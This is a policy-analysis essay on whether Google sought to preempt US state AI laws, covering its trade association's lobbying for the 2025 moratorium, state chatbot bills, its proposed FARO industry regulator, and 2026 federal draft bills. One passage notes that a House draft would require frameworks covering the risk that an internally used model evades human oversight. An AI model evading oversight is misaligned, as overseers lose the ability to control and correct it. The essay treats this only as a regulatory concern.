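On May 19, INCOMPAS (2025) sent Guthrie a letter supporting the AI provision. Pickering gave the bill the "strongest endorsement" and singled out its "critical temporary moratorium on state regulations". On June 30, the day before the Senate vote, INCOMPAS's *Cruz AI Framework* (2025) praised Cruz for a "balanced approach". The association's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but also smaller data, energy and infrastructure companies.

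Google's membership in INCOMPAS alone would be weak evidence of what Google wanted, as Anthropic's membership in TechNet showed. It counts for more here because Bloomberg Government reported that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations", including INCOMPAS, in this fight. If Google had disliked the moratorium, it could also have said so publicly, as Anthropic's chief executive did. But no public evidence shows whether Google asked INCOMPAS to campaign or how the association chose its position.

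On June 18, the Financial Times reported from unnamed sources that lobbyists acting for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban. Other outlets interpreted this report differently. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* describes lobbyists for the companies pressing the Senate and, separately, Pickering's work for INCOMPAS. AppleInsider says that INCOMPAS was lobbying on its members' behalf. Obsolete describes a single lobbyist working for all four companies.

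The Financial Times report is good evidence that people lobbied for the ban on Google's behalf, but weaker evidence that Google employees did. If Google's own lobbyists were asking senators for the ban, Google was actively seeking a law much broader than the narrow version of its March request. If the lobbyists worked for INCOMPAS, the report adds little to what Pickering was saying openly.

### Google's public position, compared with Microsoft's and Anthropic's

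Google did little in June to clarify whether it supported the moratorium. According to AppleInsider, none of the four companies would comment to the Financial Times, and Google did not reply when Obsolete asked about preemption. Companies often decline to comment, so this isn't evidence of a position either way. News stories named Google among the companies that wanted to block state rules, but *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) says Google had "previously argued" for this, which fits its March filing and does not establish that it endorsed the moratorium.

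Microsoft was more forthcoming, even though it had not mentioned preemption in its March comments to the White House. During the campaign, Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, argued for national rules in the company's own name, telling Bloomberg that the country could not afford "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". He did not endorse a ten-year ban in the quoted remark.

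Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a New York Times op-ed, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but expected AI to change the world fundamentally within as little as two years, so he considered a ten-year ban reckless. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Google's March filing had also called for a national framework, so Google could have made the same objection without abandoning its request.

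An unnamed tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium came from Andreessen Horowitz. The larger companies "all wanted it", in Obsolete's paraphrase of the lobbyist, but avoided asking for it directly because they worried that requesting blanket deregulation would look greedy. This is one anonymous person's view of a whole industry, and it does not single out Google. But it fits the rest of the evidence well, and it seems more likely than not that Google wanted the moratorium to pass and was content to let INCOMPAS ask for it.

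In August, after the Senate vote, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) listed Google, OpenAI and Meta among the companies still pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

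## Do Google's arguments hold up, and has it backed the national rules it called for?

Google's complaint about differing state laws is plausible, but there is little measured evidence for it. Its argument that the federal government should lead on national security is stronger, though it does not show that states should stop regulating AI before Congress acts. Google has since proposed its own national rules, which go further than its March 2025 filing. They would still bind frontier developers less than the bills members of Congress drafted in 2026, and Google is not known to have endorsed any of those bills.

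### Does a patchwork do the harm claimed?

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said in a Fox News interview on November 30, 2025 that state legislatures had more than 1,000 AI bills before them. He asked how American companies could cope with so many different rules and still compete with China.

The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on AI companies, since most bills fail and few of the rest put duties on those companies. Frazier and Thierer make a better argument about what happens when several states pass similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, required an annual outside inspection. They argue that if a handful of states copied this requirement, AI companies would need different auditors in different states, each using different metrics. Repeated audits of the same model would cost money and might not make it safer. OpenAI's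 chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company would comply with 50 sets of rules.

Frazier and Thierer add that large companies can absorb these costs more easily than startups and open-source developers. That is a fair objection to laws on everyday uses of AI, which apply to small businesses. It is less convincing against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, whose cost thresholds excluded nearly all startups.

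The usual reply is that state laws differ but seldom contradict one another. For example, Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required businesses to keep their impact assessments for at least three years, while California's rules on automated hiring tools require employers to keep the related data for four. An employer in both states can satisfy both by keeping everything for four years.

Following the strictest rule everywhere can have drawbacks. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares two chatbot bills from early 2026 that had different tests for when their protections for children applied. Arizona's covered account holders who were minors, while Hawaii's applied when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. A company could use the broader test everywhere, but the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google and OpenAI, argued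 that Hawaii's wording might push companies to verify ages or collect more data about users.

If every company follows the strictest state's AI law, that state in effect makes policy for the other 49, whose voters had no say in it. This seems a more serious objection to state laws than the risk that they contradict each other, and it applies especially to California.

So far, though, state laws have tended to converge. New York's legislators dropped the audit requirement that worried Frazier and Thierer, and the state later brought its law closer to California's SB 53. Frazier and Thierer themselves mention a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states that was trying to write a uniform law on AI discrimination. Early in 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By June, 11 states had passed chatbot laws, which Eichen and Leong's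 *Chatbot laws* (2026) describes as "broadly similar".

Neither Pichai nor Frazier and Thierer estimate the cost of complying with differing state laws, and for frontier developers it may be too early to measure, because New York will not begin enforcing the RAISE Act until January 2027. Some indirect evidence suggests that the cost to Google is modest. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper on federal policy, says that most frontier labs already have the kind of safety framework that state frontier laws require. For those companies, the laws mainly add reporting duties and the threat of penalties.

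The argument about China depends on how much state laws burden developers. If dozens of states required their own audits or approvals before a release, American developers could lose valuable time. A few overlapping duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents are unlikely to have that effect.

### Should states have to wait for Congress?

The best argument for federal control is expertise. Google says in its white paper that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security because of its role, capabilities and access to intelligence. This is convincing for testing, because an evaluator judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may need classified information about real weapons programs, which a state agency would rarely have.

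Frazier and Thierer go further, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce so that it can take the lead, even if it is slow to act. They would eventually accept some light federal rules, such as minimum transparency standards, but call these "secondary" to removing the states' powers at once.

The objection to preemption is that nothing would replace the state laws on catastrophic risk. States can still act when the federal government leads. A federal agency can test a model for dangerous abilities while New York requires its developer to keep a safety protocol and report incidents. The two could conflict if a state made a developer publish sensitive findings, but legislators can avoid this by allowing redactions, as SB 1047 did.

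A temporary pause can also last a long time. One precedent Frazier and Thierer cite is a 2004 law that limited federal safety regulation of commercial human spaceflight while the industry was young, and that moratorium does not expire until 2028.

Events since the Senate vote have strengthened the objection. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier safety laws. The House moratorium would have made them unenforceable, and Congress had passed no equivalent safety law by summer 2026. The main federal step was an executive order that President Trump signed that June. It set up reviews of new frontier models, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as voluntary.

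Trump had already tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to create a national framework. According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), he also asked Congress not to preempt state child-safety laws, and this exception encouraged both Republican and Democratic states to regulate chatbots.

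Google is not known to have taken a public position on the December order. In his interview eleven days earlier, Pichai complained about state bills, which fits the order's aims. But someone can want a national approach without wanting the Justice Department to sue the states, so the interview shouldn't count as an endorsement.

### Google's record on state bills

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, doubts that companies asking for federal rules really want them. He accuses them of telling states to leave AI to Congress and then blocking legislation there. If this is true of Google, one would expect it to resist both state and federal binding rules.

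Google's record in the states is mixed. Like OpenAI and Meta, it raised concerns about SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it. But that bill was unusually demanding, and a company could oppose it and still accept a milder one. In the white paper, Google says it has "supported U.S. state legislation" requiring frontier AI frameworks and measures such as transparency and incident reporting.

Google does not name the legislation. The description would fit SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and perhaps the Illinois law. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but no similar statement from Google is known for either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Google may have supported one of them in private or backed a different bill. Its claim is hard to check without a name or a date, and support offered after a law had passed would mean much less than support before it passed.

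The evidence about chatbots is better. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Google had voiced support for bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. They were among six state bills that resembled a law Oregon had just passed. A Google representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing on March 18.

The bills differed from Oregon's in ways that would help companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service, which Transformer thought could cover Google and Meta. The most restrictive let only the state's attorney general enforce the law, so an injured family could not sue under it. Critics said weak laws would let legislators feel they had solved the problem. The Chamber of Progress's Koustubh Bagchi had not seen any model bill, but said Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers. Google did not answer Transformer's questions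 about its role. In September, NPR also reported on Google's part in drafting state chatbot bills.

Promoting similar text in several states is one way to reduce a patchwork when Congress has not acted, and chatbot laws fall outside the narrow version of what Google asked for in March 2025. Helping to write these laws is therefore not necessarily hypocritical, though it may look that way for a company that complains about state laws. Google also had a practical reason to get involved, since Trump had asked Congress to spare child-safety laws and state chatbot rules were therefore likely to survive even if federal preemption passed.

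The exemptions are harder to defend, because uniform laws would have met Google's stated concern just as well without them. Google's work on these bills therefore suggests that it cares about how strict state laws are, not only whether they match.

### How would FARO work?

Google published its white paper on June 25, 2026. Its main proposal is a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that AI companies would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the overseer. The closest model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

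A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, a model could count as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology would then replace this with a test of what a model can do, such as whether it could meaningfully help with a cyberattack or give expert-level help in making a chemical or biological weapon. FARO's board would include independent directors and industry representatives.

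Each developer would write its own safety framework, defining levels of risk and the safeguards for each, and explaining how it protects unreleased models from theft and responds to serious incidents. Auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. Before releasing a significantly new model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Once FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors could check the models against them.

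Google's wording leaves it unclear how much of this would be compulsory:

| Step | Google's wording | Would it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Developers "should" | Probably, but each developer would set its own risk thresholds |
| Annual audit of procedures | Labs "could" hire auditors | Unclear |
| Attestation before release | Labs "would attest" | Apparently, though Google names no penalty for a false one |
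| Early access for the federal government | Labs "should" provide it | Not under the June executive order that Google cites |
| Audit against technical standards | Labs "could be required" to undergo it | Possibly, once the standards exist |

Google's descriptions of the audits differ. The white paper compares FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules on their members, and says FARO should be able to "enforce" scientific measures of safety. But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). The white paper also does not say that FARO could fine a developer or stop a release, whereas FINRA can fine and expel its members.

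Even so, FARO would be a real change from the March 2025 filing, which relied on voluntary evaluations and opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. An attestation before release is a mild checkpoint. In the Lawfare podcast interview *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Walker says Google wants a private body because models advance every few months, faster than Congress can revise a statute, and because such a body could pay enough to hire good computer scientists. He says FARO would complement classified government testing rather than replace it.

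In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, questions whether such a body could be independent. The companies it regulated would fund it, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Gondwe is also troubled that Google wants the board to weigh safety against how fast American companies can get their models to market. He argues that if delay counts as a national loss under FARO's mission, FARO will find it harder to hold back a model whose safety is still in doubt.

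Gondwe proposes several safeguards for the plan rather than rejecting it. Directors representing the public would hold a majority on FARO's board, the law would require companies to fund FARO, and rules would limit how easily staff move between FARO and the companies. FARO would also publish summaries of audit findings. The summaries seem especially important because Google wants auditors to submit their final reports to FARO confidentially, after companies have had a chance to address the findings. Without summaries, the public might never learn whether a company had kept its published promises.

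Google is much more definite about everyday AI. It says federal law should require chatbots to disclose that they are not sentient, restrict reward features that encourage children to overuse them, and direct users who ask about self-harm to crisis resources. It also wants Congress to require watermarks in AI-generated media. Google has an interest in that requirement, since its example of a suitable watermark is its own technology, SynthID. Still, these requests for binding national rules are evidence against the idea that Google opposes all regulation.

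The white paper calls for a "unified framework" for the leading labs, but it never uses the word "preempt" or says whether state frontier laws would remain in force alongside FARO. Google may have softened its position since March 2025, or it may have avoided a word that had become unpopular. It has not publicly withdrawn its earlier request.

### Has Google backed a federal bill?

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft close to that request on June 4, 2026, three weeks before the white paper came out. Roll Call reports that it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and leave laws on their use alone. That scope resembles the narrow wording of Google's March filing.

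Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would impose federal duties. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks covering how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their models from theft, and respond to serious incidents. The frameworks would also cover risks from models a company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards.

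Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling and prevent states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. These worries are reasonable because AI can change a lot in three years. But the objection that nothing would replace the state laws is much weaker against this bill than it was against the moratorium.

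The draft bill was a good opportunity for Google to show that it wanted binding federal rules along with preemption. Google is not known to have publicly endorsed the draft, and its white paper does not mention it. On July 23, members of the House introduced a narrower bill based on the draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

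Senate negotiators were considering stronger measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones.

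The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The outcome matters a great deal to Google because its plan would give much of the work of setting and checking standards to an industry-funded body. Google is not known to have taken a public position on the Senate draft either.

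By September 29, the talks had stalled. Senator Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election. Nothing in that account suggests that Google caused the delay. Wiener's charge that companies block Congress therefore remains unproven in Google's case, though Google has done little in public to help pass a binding frontier bill.
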